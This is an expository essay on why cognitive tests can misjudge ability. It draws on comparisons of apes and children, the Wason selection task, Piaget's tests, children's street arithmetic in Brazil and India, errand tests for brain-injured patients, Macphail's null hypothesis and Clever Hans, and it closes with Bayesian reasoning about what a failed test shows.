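In *Imitative learning of artificial fruit processing in children (homo sapiens) and chimpanzees*, Whiten, Custance and colleagues (1996) used an "artificial fruit" with three main parts, each of which could be removed in two ways. Their subjects saw only one of the ways. Children aged two to four imitated what they had seen for two of the parts. Horowitz (2003), in *Do humans ape?*, tested adults. According to the University of Sussex's *Revealing animal strengths*, a page about Leavens's research, the adults behaved much like the chimpanzees, and both groups differed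 from the young children. Adults can obviously imitate, so perhaps they saw how the fruit opened and had no reason to copy the details.

In another test, chimpanzees did better than children. An experimenter looked at a point above whichever of two containers held a reward. Six-year-old chimpanzees used this cue, but three-year-old children did not. Povinelli and his colleagues argued that the children failed because they understood attention better. In their view, the children realised that the experimenter was not looking at the container, while the chimpanzees merely followed the direction of the head. When Leavens and his students repeated the test with university students, these participants used the cue as easily as the chimpanzees had, which by Povinelli's reasoning would imply that they too understood attention poorly.

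Giving the test to human adults can reveal that it misses an ability in people, but their success does not show that the test is fair to apes. Adults could probably cover both exits of a forked pipe easily, even if the posture is awkward for an orangutan.

### Two tools for one tube

In the Goualougo Triangle, a forest area in the Republic of Congo, wild chimpanzees open underground termite nests with a stout stick and then fish for the insects with a thinner probe. They usually arrive with both tools, and observers have never seen one bring only the stout stick. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, adapted this task for people. A small bucket containing a reward stood at the bottom of a narrow transparent tube with foil over the top. Participants needed a pointed tool to pierce the foil and a hooked pipe cleaner to lift the bucket. They could also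 choose two useless strips of paper, and nobody told them how many items to take.

Martin-Ordas counted a participant as having planned both steps only if they picked exactly the two right tools before trying any. At most 13 per cent of the four- and five-year-olds in any group did so. Among adults, 67 per cent did so when the tube was in view, but only 27 per cent when it was in another room. Yet every adult eventually got the reward, as did all the five-year-olds in the first experiment.

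In a second experiment with adults, participants could choose only once. With the tube out of sight, 46 per cent now picked the right pair. With it in view, 85 per cent did according to the paper's text, but 74 per cent according to its table. Martin-Ordas suggests that adults plan selectively and do not make the effort when a mistake has minor consequences.

The scoring also made adults look less prudent than they were. In the second experiment, 13 per cent of those who could not see the tube took all four items, which counted as a failure. But taking all four is sensible when one is unsure what will be needed, much like covering both exits of a fork.

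The chimpanzees were doing something familiar, whereas the human participants had never used the tube before and, in the first experiment, could return for another tool. These results therefore do not show that chimpanzees plan better than people. But researchers often require an animal to solve an unfamiliar problem on the first attempt, without training, before they credit it with foresight. By that standard, most of the adults who had to choose a tool in another room in the first experiment would have failed.

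### How rarely anyone checks the tests

People who design cognitive tests for humans regularly check whether the tests measure the intended abilities and give similar results when repeated. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) found that researchers have rarely done this for animals. In one exception, chimpanzees repeated 13 tasks after two years and performed about as well overall. This suggests the results are consistent, but a test that puts apes at a disadvantage may do so both times.

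The 13 tasks came from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that Herrmann and colleagues introduced in 2007. Children aged two and a half did better than chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the social tasks but not on the physical ones. In one social task, subjects had to copy a human's solution, so only the children saw a member of their own species demonstrate it. When other researchers tested more species with the battery, monkeys and lemurs scored about as well overall as great apes, while parrots performed at chance on most tasks, including kinds of task that parrots had passed in other studies. The review concludes that some of the tasks are probably not valid or sensitive enough to reveal differences between species. If so, the battery is also a weak basis for conclusions about humans and apes.

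Temperament, rearing and attention can also affect scores. Bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on some physical tasks. Chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in poor conditions did worse on a learning task as adults, even after at least six years in the same facility as the others. But another study found no difference between mother-raised and nursery-raised chimpanzees. Marmosets found hidden food more reliably when they chose among nine containers instead of two, probably because guessing would succeed only 11 per cent of the time instead of half.

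Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart conclude that such influences are a minor source of error if experimenters control for them, and that test design is the larger problem. Many of the controls they recommend, such as stopping when an animal loses interest, help researchers compare animals with one another, but do not correct for children's experience of growing up among people who point at things.

### What researchers can match

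Some differences are easy to remove. Researchers can use the same distances and responses for both groups, keep parents out of sight, and include older humans as well as children. They can even use the same enclosure, as Wolfle and Wolfle did in 1939 when they tested humans and chimpanzees in the same cages. Subjects can also watch demonstrators of their own species, as in a conformity experiment that Haun and Tomasello (2016) defend. A good comparison would also include a control condition for each species and groups with different upbringings, to show how much scores vary within a species.

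Researchers cannot fully match the upbringing of apes and children. Nobody could ethically raise children the way captive apes live, and many researchers now consider it wrong to raise apes in human homes, partly because some of those apes later suffered badly. Leavens and colleagues propose long training instead. Children need about nine months to learn to follow a pointing gesture to something nearby, and almost twice as long if it is behind them, so a few minutes' exposure is not enough. But long training may teach apes the answer, a risk described in section 1.

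Matching apes and children by age is also difficult, because an ape and a child of the same age are at different stages of life. Even identical conditions can be unequal, since a cage is familiar to a zoo chimpanzee but may frighten a toddler. Researchers can measure a barrier's effect on children by testing them with and without it, but this would not measure its effect on apes.

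## People whose results differ between the laboratory and everyday life

When a chimpanzee fails a test of foresight, it may lack foresight, or the test may have failed to detect it. People are easier to judge, because someone who fails a test may do much the same thing correctly every day. Comparing the test result with everyday performance shows how much the task format matters, but not whether both rely on the same ability.

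### Four cards and a rule

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in the 1960s. In a common version, a person sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The person has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule.

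The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K and the 4 cannot break it, because the rule allows a consonant to have any number behind it. *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students to whom Wason gave the problem chose A and 7, while 46 per cent of the whole group chose A and 4, and 33 per cent chose only A.

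In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida asked people to imagine that they were police officers checking whether four drinkers were following a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card had a person's age on one side and their drink on the other, and the four visible sides showed a beer, a Coke, an age of 22 and an age of 16. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75 per cent of the subjects correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old. This problem has the same logical form as the one that nearly all of Wason's students had failed, with the beer corresponding to the A and the 16-year-old to the 7.

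Later experiments found a smaller gap. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 of them and sorted the rules into three kinds: abstract, everyday (such as how someone travels to a particular town) and deontic (what people may or must do). Among people who made one of the four standard selections, 19 per cent were right with abstract rules, 29 per cent with everyday rules and 64 per cent with deontic rules. These figures are somewhat too high because they leave out people who chose other combinations. In one experiment with 351 people, 20 chose correctly, which is 9 per cent of those who made a standard selection but 6 per cent of everyone.

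An everyday subject helps a little, and a rule about what is allowed helps much more, though this benefit varies. In 1972, British subjects did well with a rule about postage, when sealed letters cost more to send than open ones. Griggs and Cox could not reproduce the result with Americans, presumably because the Americans did not know the rule, as Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that people did surprisingly badly on a realistic rule about skydivers and parachutes, while the slower participants did quite well on an arbitrary rule about French words and positive numbers.

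### Why the beer is easier

The psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed in 1989 that people have a specialised mental mechanism for detecting cheats in social contracts, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting the condition for it. This mechanism would detect an under-age drinker but not a 7 with an A on the back. If Cosmides is right, people solve the drinking problem with this narrower ability, and their success does not show a hidden ability to reason with "if".

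Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) looked instead at how people understand the rule before they reason about it. They proposed that people choose the cards that then seem relevant. A rule about beer and age makes people think of an under-age drinker, so they choose the beer and the 16-year-old. A rule about vowels and even numbers makes them think of a vowel with an even number, so they choose the A and the 4. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) tested this by varying what the same rule made relevant. They could steer people towards either pair of cards, whether they asked if the rule was true or if someone had broken it.

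That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the cards to measure reasoning. In *Use or misuse of the selection task*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) concluded that researchers had "grossly overestimated" the task's value for studying inference. Cosmides and her colleagues had argued that the cheat-detecting mechanism acts before general comprehension does, which would make the task useful.

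The tasks in the two versions also differ. Wason's students had to find out whether a rule was true, while Griggs and Cox's subjects took the rule for granted and looked for people who might be breaking it. A police officer who finds a 16-year-old with a beer has not refuted the law. Someone could be good at catching offenders and bad at testing claims, so the drinking version is not a good control for the abstract one.

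Ragni and colleagues counted 15 theories of the selection task and called the number embarrassing. They found that people choose cards in combination rather than judging each one separately, which would rule out several of the theories. They prefer a theory from 1970, which holds that people start with the cards the rule mentions and that only some then look for cards that could break it. Critics quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* reply that this model often fails to fit the data and that the field is still far from narrowing down its theories.

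Whichever theory is right, most people can understand the abstract problem. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird found that people could agree that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and still not choose to turn the 7 over. A later meta-analysis by Ragni and colleagues (abstract in Khemlani, 2018, *50 years of the selection task*) also found that people who got feedback over repeated attempts moved from choosing cards that fit the rule to choosing cards that could break it. At first, people seem not to think of looking for a counterexample, much as some three-year-olds at the forked tube may not have thought of using their second hand.

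### A naughty teddy and two policemen

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested whether children understand conservation, the principle that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. In the version for number, an adult lays out two equal rows of counters and asks whether they have the same number. The adult then spreads out one row and asks again. Children under about six often say that the longer row has more, and Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand conservation.

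James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected in 1974 that the adult's behaviour was misleading the children. An adult who deliberately moves the counters and then repeats the question seems to hint that something important has changed. In a study of 80 children in Edinburgh, they therefore had a "naughty teddy" mess up the row, apparently by accident. JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, reports a comparison of this kind in which children answered correctly 12 per cent of the time after a deliberate change and 62 per cent after an accidental one. Simply Psychology's *Conservation (Piaget)* reports that children also do better when the question is asked only once, after the change.

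The teddy may also have made the test too easy. A child busy watching a toy misbehave might not think about the counters and just repeat the first answer. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye checked this in 1986 by having the teddy really add or remove a counter. The accident then made children do worse, because they were more inclined to say that nothing had changed. Some of the correct answers in the original study were therefore probably false positives. This objection is weaker against the one-question version, since the child has no earlier answer to repeat.

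Martin Hughes, a student of Donaldson's, revised another of Piaget's tests. Piaget had shown children a model of three mountains and asked them to pick the picture showing what a doll on the other side would see. Children under about seven tended to pick their own view. Hughes used two small walls that crossed in the middle and two toy policemen, and asked children to hide a boy doll where neither policeman could see him. Thirty children aged three and a half to five gave correct answers about 90 per cent of the time.

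Small children understand the idea of hiding from the police, and Hughes made sure they followed the game by practising with them and correcting their mistakes. But the game also requires less than Piaget's mountain test. To hide the doll, a child has to work out *whether* a policeman can see it, while choosing the right picture of the mountains requires working out *how* they look from the other side, including which one is on the left. The developmental psychologist John Flavell treated these as separate achievements, the second of which comes later. Hughes showed that four-year-olds are not as self-centred as Piaget had thought, but not that they could do what the mountain test required.

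### Coconuts in Recife

For both of Piaget's tests, the evidence that children could do better came from another experiment. With street arithmetic, researchers can compare test performance with what children do when they are not in an experiment, or do not know that they are in one.

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, studied five street vendors in Recife, Brazil, aged 9 to 15. The interviewers posed as customers and asked 63 questions, such as what several coconuts would cost or how much change was due. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test of word problems and bare sums, with 99 questions in all, based on the same numbers and operations. The children solved 98.2 per cent of the problems at the stall, 73.7 per cent of the word problems and 36.8 per cent of the bare sums.

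The children used a different method at the stall, rather than doing the same calculation more carefully. One 12-year-old worked out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting from the price of three, 105, and adding 35 to get 140. With 35 × 4 on paper, the child multiplied 5 by 4, carried the 2, added it to the 3 *before* multiplying, and wrote 200. A child thinking about coconuts has some idea of what they should cost, but on paper the child had only digits and a half-remembered procedure to work with.

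Every child took the formal test second, which should have helped, since they had already worked with the same numbers. Carraher and colleagues also counted the child's spoken answer in both settings, so bad handwriting did not cause the errors. The study's main weakness is that it tested only five children, one of whom had spent a single year in school and had probably not learned multiplication there. The children may also have known many of their prices by heart.

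### Potatoes in Kolkata and Delhi

Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues dealt with both problems in a much larger study, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to The Hechinger Report, their field staff posed as shoppers and bought deliberately odd quantities from more than 1,400 child sellers in Delhi and Kolkata. A shopper might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The seller, who would not have memorised prices for such quantities, had to work out 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and hand back 163.

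MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work* reports that 201 working children in Kolkata solved math problems at work correctly 95 to 98 per cent of the time by the second try. On a standard national test, only 32 per cent of them could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54 per cent could do two subtractions with two-digit numbers. A second part of the study found the same pattern among 400 working children in Delhi. Only about 15 per cent of those who also went to school had reached average proficiency in mathematics.

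These findings match the Brazilian result, with better evidence. The researchers also tested 200 pupils from 17 Delhi schools who did not work in markets. With pencil, paper, unlimited time and one chance to correct themselves, 96 per cent of these pupils solved typical problems. In a pretend market, only 60 per cent did, even though they still had paper and unlimited time.

A third part, with more than 200 children in Delhi, compared the two groups directly:

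| Problem | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Market transaction, limited time, no paper | 85% | 10% |
| Division and subtraction on paper | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a boy buying two vegetables, no aids | About a third | Under 1% |

The first row exaggerates how badly schoolchildren cope with markets, because the pupils also had to work without paper. A child who has only ever multiplied on paper may fail at any mental arithmetic. The pretend market is better evidence, because the pupils could still use paper and had the same amount of time, but scored 36 points lower. One plausible reason is that they had to decide for themselves what to multiply and what to subtract, which a worksheet normally shows them. Banerjee's explanation is that they had learned a procedure without understanding it.

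The last row shows that the working children also struggled with a story about buying vegetables. Only about a third of them solved it, although it is about as close to their daily work as a school exercise is likely to get. Perhaps the story was harder than the real transaction, or perhaps being taken aside for a test put them off. Either way, mentioning a market in a question does not recreate the conditions in which these children calculate well, so test designers who add shops and fruit to abstract problems should not expect children to do as well as they do at a stall.

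### Fine in the clinic, lost in the street

People can also do better on tests than in everyday life. In 1991, the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of tests meant to detect this kind of damage. Yet all three had great trouble organising their daily lives.

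Shallice and Burgess sent the patients to a shopping street with a list of errands. They had to buy a few simple items, such as a loaf of brown bread, be at a certain place after 15 minutes, and find out several facts, such as which place in Britain had been coldest the day before. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little as possible and not entering a shop without buying something. None of the errands was hard, but the patients did much worse than healthy people, leaving errands undone and breaking rules. Shallice and Burgess could rule out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations.

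The normal scores wrongly indicated that these patients could manage alone. In a typical clinical test, the examiner presents one task at a time, says when to begin and stop, and keeps the patient's attention on it. The tests missed the problem because the examiner did the organising that managing alone requires and that the patient cannot do.

Shallice and Burgess also found the problem away from the street, in a desk test that gave the patients 15 minutes to do some of each of six simple jobs, including dictation, arithmetic and naming pictures. The patients again did badly, typically by spending too long on one job. The test does not resemble shopping, but it reveals the problem because nobody tells the patient when to switch jobs. Identifying this feature is more useful than a general complaint that clinics are artificial.

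The pattern seen in those three patients has held up in larger studies. In 2003, Nick Alderman and colleagues gave a simplified errands test to 50 patients with brain injuries or disease and to 46 healthy people, and many patients who had passed standard tests failed this one. Naomi Chaytor and colleagues reported in 2006 that a set of standard tests of planning and self-control accounted for 18 to 20 per cent of the variation in how well patients managed in daily life. A correlation of that size, about 0.43, is useful for groups but a poor basis for telling one patient that it is safe to live alone. Some of the unexplained variation must come from the imperfect questionnaires that measured daily life. Errands tests also have practical drawbacks, because every shopping street is different and a patient who comes back without the bread may have forgotten it, run out of time or got lost.

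### The same ability or a narrower one

One objection to claims of hidden competence is that the school test may not have missed any ability in a child who can price onions but cannot do division on paper. Arithmetic is valuable because the same operations work for onions, bus timetables and bare numbers. If the child can calculate only at a vegetable stall, that ability is knowledge of vegetable stalls rather than of arithmetic, and the low mark in mathematics is correct.

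The usual reply is that a page of sums is a particular setting too, with conventions that take years to learn. StatsChat's *Abstract isn't the same as logical* (2016) makes this point about the selection task, which a newspaper had presented as a test of how logical its readers were. The post argues that handling conditionals abstractly is a useful specialised skill but is not the same as logic. On this view, the abstract test also measures a narrow ability rather than the general one, and that ability is common among people who write tests.

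The Brazilian study does not show which of these views is right, because all its children did better at the stall. The Indian study gives at least a partial answer. If the written test measured general arithmetic, pupils who passed it should have been able to use their arithmetic at a market, and many could not. This strongly supports the second view of written tests. It does not show that the market children had the general ability, since their skills did not transfer well to written problems. Duflo concludes that teaching only concrete problems would be a mistake, because children need both concrete and abstract problems.

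An ability can be more or less general, and researchers can find out how far it extends by changing the content of a task a little at a time. The market children could handle quantities that nobody normally buys. An earlier working paper on such children, *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, found that many could also work out imaginary sales of goods they did not sell. Their skill is therefore much broader than a list of remembered prices, but narrower than the arithmetic in the curriculum. A school test that records only their failure at division misses this skill.

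The selection task is the best evidence for the objection. People's success with the beer-drinking rule does not carry over to the rule about vowels and even numbers, and it carries over only weakly to everyday rules that have nothing to do with permission. Ragni and colleagues note that people also do well with some deontic rules they have never met before, so the limit is not familiarity as such. People seem to be good at spotting violations of almost any permission rule, which is a fairly wide ability, though not the one Wason was trying to test.

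The objection is much weaker against the one-question version of Piaget's test. Asking the question only once removes a misleading hint without making the counters more familiar or giving away the answer, so the extra children who pass probably understood number all along. Hughes's policeman task is different because it tested an easier ability in place of the one in question.

Chimpanzees that cover both ends of a U-shaped tube on the bars of their own enclosure can be given the same check as the market children, by testing whether they also prepare for two outcomes when the apparatus and the movement are new to them. If they do so only at the tube, "foresight" is too broad a name for their ability.

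Shallice and Burgess's patients are the one case the objection cannot explain, because they failed at familiar errands, such as buying bread, that they had done all their lives, yet passed unfamiliar tests in the clinic. Their narrower ability was the one those tests measured, doing a single task well while someone else kept track of the rest.

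## From failing a test to lacking an ability: the argument step by step

Researchers who conclude from a failed test that a subject lacks an ability are relying on a short argument:

1. A subject with the ability would pass this test.
2. This subject failed the test.
3. So this subject lacks the ability.

The argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. Premise 2 is usually easy to check, since someone has filmed the trial or counted the errors. Premise 1 carries the weight. It is true only if any subject with the ability would also

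- notice the relevant objects and events, and remember them for as long as the test requires;
- understand what counts as success;
- want the reward, and want all of it rather than half;
- be calm enough, and willing enough, to work with the experimenter;
- think of the required response and be able to make it;
- use the ability here, instead of a habit that works nearly as well;
- get credit for success under the scoring rule.

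If even one condition is not met, premise 1 is false. For example, an ape that is content with half the food will fail at the fork even if it foresees both outcomes. Children can fail simply because they don't understand the question, as *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) points out.

### What one failure is worth

Even capable subjects sometimes fail good tests, because they make mistakes or lose interest, so premise 1 is never strictly true. It is more useful to ask how often capable subjects fail.

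Suppose 200 animals take a test and half of them have the ability it is meant to detect. Of the 100 that lack it, 95 fail and 5 pass by luck. The apparatus is awkward, so 60 of the 100 capable animals also fail. That makes 155 failures, 60 of them by capable animals, so an animal that fails has a 39 per cent chance of having the ability. If the apparatus suited the animals and only 5 of the capable ones failed, there would be 100 failures, and an animal that failed would have a 5 per cent chance of having the ability.

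The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(able, given a failure) = P(able) × P(failure if able) / [P(able) × P(failure if able) + P(unable) × P(failure if unable)]

| Test | Capable animals that fail | Chance of having the ability after a failure | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward | 60% | 39% | 89% |
| Well suited | 5% | 5% | 95% |

Failing an awkward test is only weak evidence that an animal lacks the ability being tested. Passing is good evidence that the animal has it, but only if animals without the ability rarely pass.

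The conclusion also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that an ape had the ability will still be 85 per cent sure after it fails the awkward test, while someone who was 10 per cent sure will now be 7 per cent sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, and they disagree almost as much as before. A failure on the well-suited test would lower the first person's estimate from 90 per cent to 32 per cent.

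Five failures in a row are much stronger evidence of a missing ability than one failure if each result is independent of the others. In that case, five failures on the awkward test would reduce an even chance of having the ability to 9 per cent. But the posture is just as awkward on every trial. If whatever decided the first result also decides the rest, the chance stays at 39 per cent however many failures follow. The same is true of any new test that keeps the posture.

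In practice, the hard part is finding out whether the figure for capable animals is 60 per cent or 5 per cent, because nobody knows beforehand which animals have the ability.

### Goldfish, rats and pigeons

Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, extended this doubt to every comparison of intelligence between animal species. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, argued that nobody had yet shown any difference in intellect between one non-human vertebrate and another. He therefore proposed that researchers accept the null hypothesis that there are none. On this view, a chimpanzee outscores a goldfish because of contextual variables, meaning differences in perception, movement or motivation. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to language.

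The term "contextual variable" came from M. E. Bitterman, who had compared learning in fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. Bitterman saw that an experimenter cannot make a fish and a rat equally hungry, because there is no common scale for their hunger. He proposed systematic variation, in which the experimenter tests the fish at many levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them while the rat succeeds over a wide range, hunger does not explain the difference. The experimenter then varies the type of food, the required response and so on, until a difference in intellect is the only plausible explanation left. Macphail approved of the method but noted that researchers rarely used it because it takes so long.

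In 1942, Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets and then cut the reward to 16. The rats slowed down until they were slower than rats that had only ever received 16, as if they were disappointed. When Lowes and Bitterman cut a goldfish's reward from 40 worms to 4 in 1967, the fish did not slow down. Bitterman suggested that fish do not form expectations.

Macphail replied that rats do not always show the effect either. In an alley, they do not show it when the experimenter weakens a sugar solution or starts to delay the food. Young rats showed it clearly when the reward was milk but only marginally when it was pellets. He suggested that perhaps nobody had yet found the right conditions for goldfish. Bitterman answered that goldfish had not shown the effect with fish pellets, live worms or liquid food, or on several measures of behaviour. Toads and turtles gave similar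 results to goldfish, while monkeys, chimpanzees and marsupials resembled rats.

Bitterman seems to have had the stronger argument in this exchange, because the goldfish failed under so many conditions. But the failures did not show what the goldfish lacked. In his own later experiments, goldfish learned to associate two things they had seen together. That made it hard to maintain that they form no expectations, and he moved to a different explanation.

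Pigeons provide the best case on Macphail's side. In a matching task, a pigeon sees a sample figure and has to peck whichever of two other figures is the same. Researchers then introduce new figures to find out whether it has learned to match or has only memorised what to do with the old ones. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, recount how pigeons failed with the new figures if they had to peck the sample once or not at all before the choice appeared, but passed if they had to peck it 10 or 20 times. In another laboratory, 20 pecks were not enough, but pigeons that were also trained with three figures instead of two did as well as monkeys. Two figures can form only four displays, which a pigeon can memorise, while three can form twelve.

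A researcher listing possible obstacles would probably not have included the number of pecks. Macphail had admitted in 1985 that there is "no finite catalogue" of the variables that might matter.

### An excuse for every failure

Without a complete list, a defender of an animal's hidden ability can always suggest another obstacle. In a commentary printed with Macphail's article, Edmund Fantino called the null hypothesis "almost inviolate in principle", because he could not see what data would refute it. Another commentator, Juan Delius, compared it to the tobacco companies' argument that cigarettes were harmless because nobody had proved otherwise. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that a third commentary called it an epitaph for the whole field. Even *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to the hypothesis, concedes that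 it may be impossible to disprove.

Macphail answered that he was describing what had usually happened. One group reported a difference between species, and another later eliminated it. In 1981, for instance, pigeons did worse than rats at remembering which arms of a maze they had already emptied. Macphail suspected that the test conditions were responsible. In 1985, other researchers made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats had. He also accepted that test conditions could not explain every failure, and asked which contextual variable anyone would change to teach a dolphin differential calculus.

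This is a reasonable defence of looking for obstacles, but a weak defence of the null hypothesis. Earlier differences disappeared, which is a reason to doubt the next one but not to believe that all of them will disappear.

*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes a way to test the hypothesis. If only test conditions matter, more distantly related species should differ more in their results, because it is harder to design a test that suits both. Yet parrots and crows match great apes at working out where an object has gone after someone moves it inside a closed container, while lemurs, which are much more closely related to apes, fail. Lemurs can find an object they have watched move, so they understand the basic task. The container version may also demand more of their memory, but the overall pattern is strong evidence that some species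 differ in ability.

### A horse in Berlin

In the table above, a pass on either test is good evidence of the ability because only 5 per cent of animals without it pass. If 40 per cent of those animals could pass in some other way, a pass on the awkward test would be no evidence of the ability, because capable animals also pass that test 40 per cent of the time.

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, found a way to give right answers without doing arithmetic. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Hans often answered strangers correctly too, so trickery was unlikely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner. Questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when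 the count reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up.

The condition in which the questioner didn't know the answer is a good example of a control. The question, the tapping and the reward were all the same, so neither clumsiness nor boredom can explain why Hans then got the answers wrong. Hans also had a talent for reading tiny movements, which nobody had set out to test.

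In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against such mistakes, now known as Morgan's canon. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him first lift it by accident while looking out through the railings, and then slowly get better at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches. Abramson (2023), in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*, still teaches the canon as a cautionary tale.

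Critics object that the canon guards only against false positives, so anyone who follows it strictly will produce more false negatives. They also object that it assumes we can rank mental processes from low to high, and that the lower explanation is more likely to be true. Yet one rich explanation may cover ten experiments that would each need a separate lean one. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that when two closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to assume that they do so for the same reason. Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

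Researchers also apply such caution unevenly. They have been slower to suspect the test or the training when an animal fails and a person succeeds than when the reverse happens. Fantino describes how researchers trained pigeons to produce random sequences of responses after several attempts to train people to do so had failed. Researchers then looked for a better way to train people, and found one, rather than concluding that pigeons were cleverer.

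The canon is a useful reminder to test the lean explanation, but it gives no reason to believe that explanation before testing it.

### Ropes that could not settle the matter

In *More Rope Tricks* (2020), Povinelli and Henley argue that no further variations on the usual tasks will show whether chimpanzees reason about unseen things such as force. They describe an experiment with seven expert tool-using chimpanzees. Food lay on a sliding platform with a peg at the front. In some trials, a loop of rope was around the peg, and the chimpanzees always got the food. In others, the rope around the peg had two loose ends, and pulling only one usually made it slide off. Two chimpanzees succeeded with the loose rope on the first trial, and most mastered it within a few more.

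Povinelli and Henley were impressed, but they do not think the chimpanzees needed any idea of force. The chimpanzees only had to notice that the platform stayed still when they pulled one length of rope and moved when they pulled two. Povinelli and Henley call this first-order reasoning because it concerns relations that an animal can perceive. Higher-order reasoning redescribes those relations in terms of things the animal cannot perceive, such as weight or force.

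Povinelli and Henley argue that even a perfect score from the first trial would not have been evidence of higher-order reasoning. A task has to resemble something the animal already knows, or the animal will not know what to do, but then the animal may be responding to the resemblance. Researchers hope to find tasks that are familiar enough to make sense and new enough to require a deeper understanding, but they have no principled way of telling when they have succeeded. Povinelli and Henley also reject the complaint that their explanations are ad hoc, or less simple than the rich one. An animal with higher-order reasoning must also have first-order reasoning, so explaining a result by first-order reasoning alone always assumes less.

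In the table's terms, they are saying that nobody knows how often an animal with only first-order reasoning would pass. This is a serious problem, and adding more variants does not alone solve it. Vonk (2020), in *Twenty Years after Folk Physics for Apes*, thinks the argument deserves more attention than it has received.

But Povinelli and Henley go further and claim that first-order reasoning is enough to explain any result such a task could produce. Even if first-order reasoning could produce a result, it may not be likely to. A specific first-order rule, such as "avoid visible gaps", predicts success on some tasks and failure on others, and the broken-string experiments in section 4 counted against that rule. A defender can then keep suggesting new rules. Explaining every pass by some unnamed first-order rule has the same fault as explaining every failure by some unnamed contextual variable.

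Their conclusion is also narrower than their title. It covers only tasks in which researchers present objects and measure how well or how quickly animals master them, and they leave open whether another kind of task could do better. Their conclusion also does not show that failures are uninformative, since an animal that fails under many different conditions may well lack even the first-order ability that the task requires.

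### How to tell a format effect from an inability

The best single piece of evidence is a control task with the same demands, as the double tube was for the fork. Bastos and Taylor recommend giving each species such a task before the real test. In one test of self-control, the experimenter repeatedly puts food in one place, then moves it to another while the animal watches, and the animal has to resist going back to the old place. New Caledonian crows did badly at first, but after training in following a human hand as it moved among cups, they did about as well as great apes. Without the training, their poor score would have looked like a lack of self-control. But learning to follow the hand may also have weakened the pull of the old place.

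In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas proposes keeping the objects, responses and rewards the same while making only the thinking harder. He gave rats 300 odd-one-out problems, with five trials on each. They did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem but never on the first. They could evidently tell the objects apart and wanted the food, so Thomas concluded that they were learning which object led to food and had no concept of oddness.

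Macphail replied that an obstacle can impair performance on one task but not on another that looks just like it. When pigeons chose between lit food trays instead of lit keys, they made slightly more errors at first, but far fewer once the experimenter began repeatedly reversing the right answer. He also thought the rats might have found individual objects easier to learn about than oddness. He suggested using each set of objects just once, so that a rat could succeed only by choosing the odd one.

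Controls matter as much after a pass as after a failure. Schubiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which apes chose between an intact tool and a broken one, each holding a grape. Boxes hid the middles of both tools, but the ends of the broken one did not line up, and every ape preferred the intact one. Later controls suggested that the apes may have been following a rule about how the broken tools looked. According to Vonk, researchers often stop at a positive result without running such controls.

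An excuse for a failure is much more credible if it yields a prediction before the next experiment. *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* starts from the idea that chimpanzees looking for food pay little attention to people who are not rivals. The researchers therefore predicted that chimpanzees would do better when the experimenter pointed, called their name and made the grunts that chimpanzees make over food. They compared this condition with two controls, one with pointing but no sounds and one with grunts and gaze but no pointing. The chimpanzees did follow the pointing when it came with the name and the grunts. If they had done no better than in the controls, that would have counted against the excuse. An excuse made only after a failure, such as that the chimpanzees may not have been interested, has not been tested in this way.

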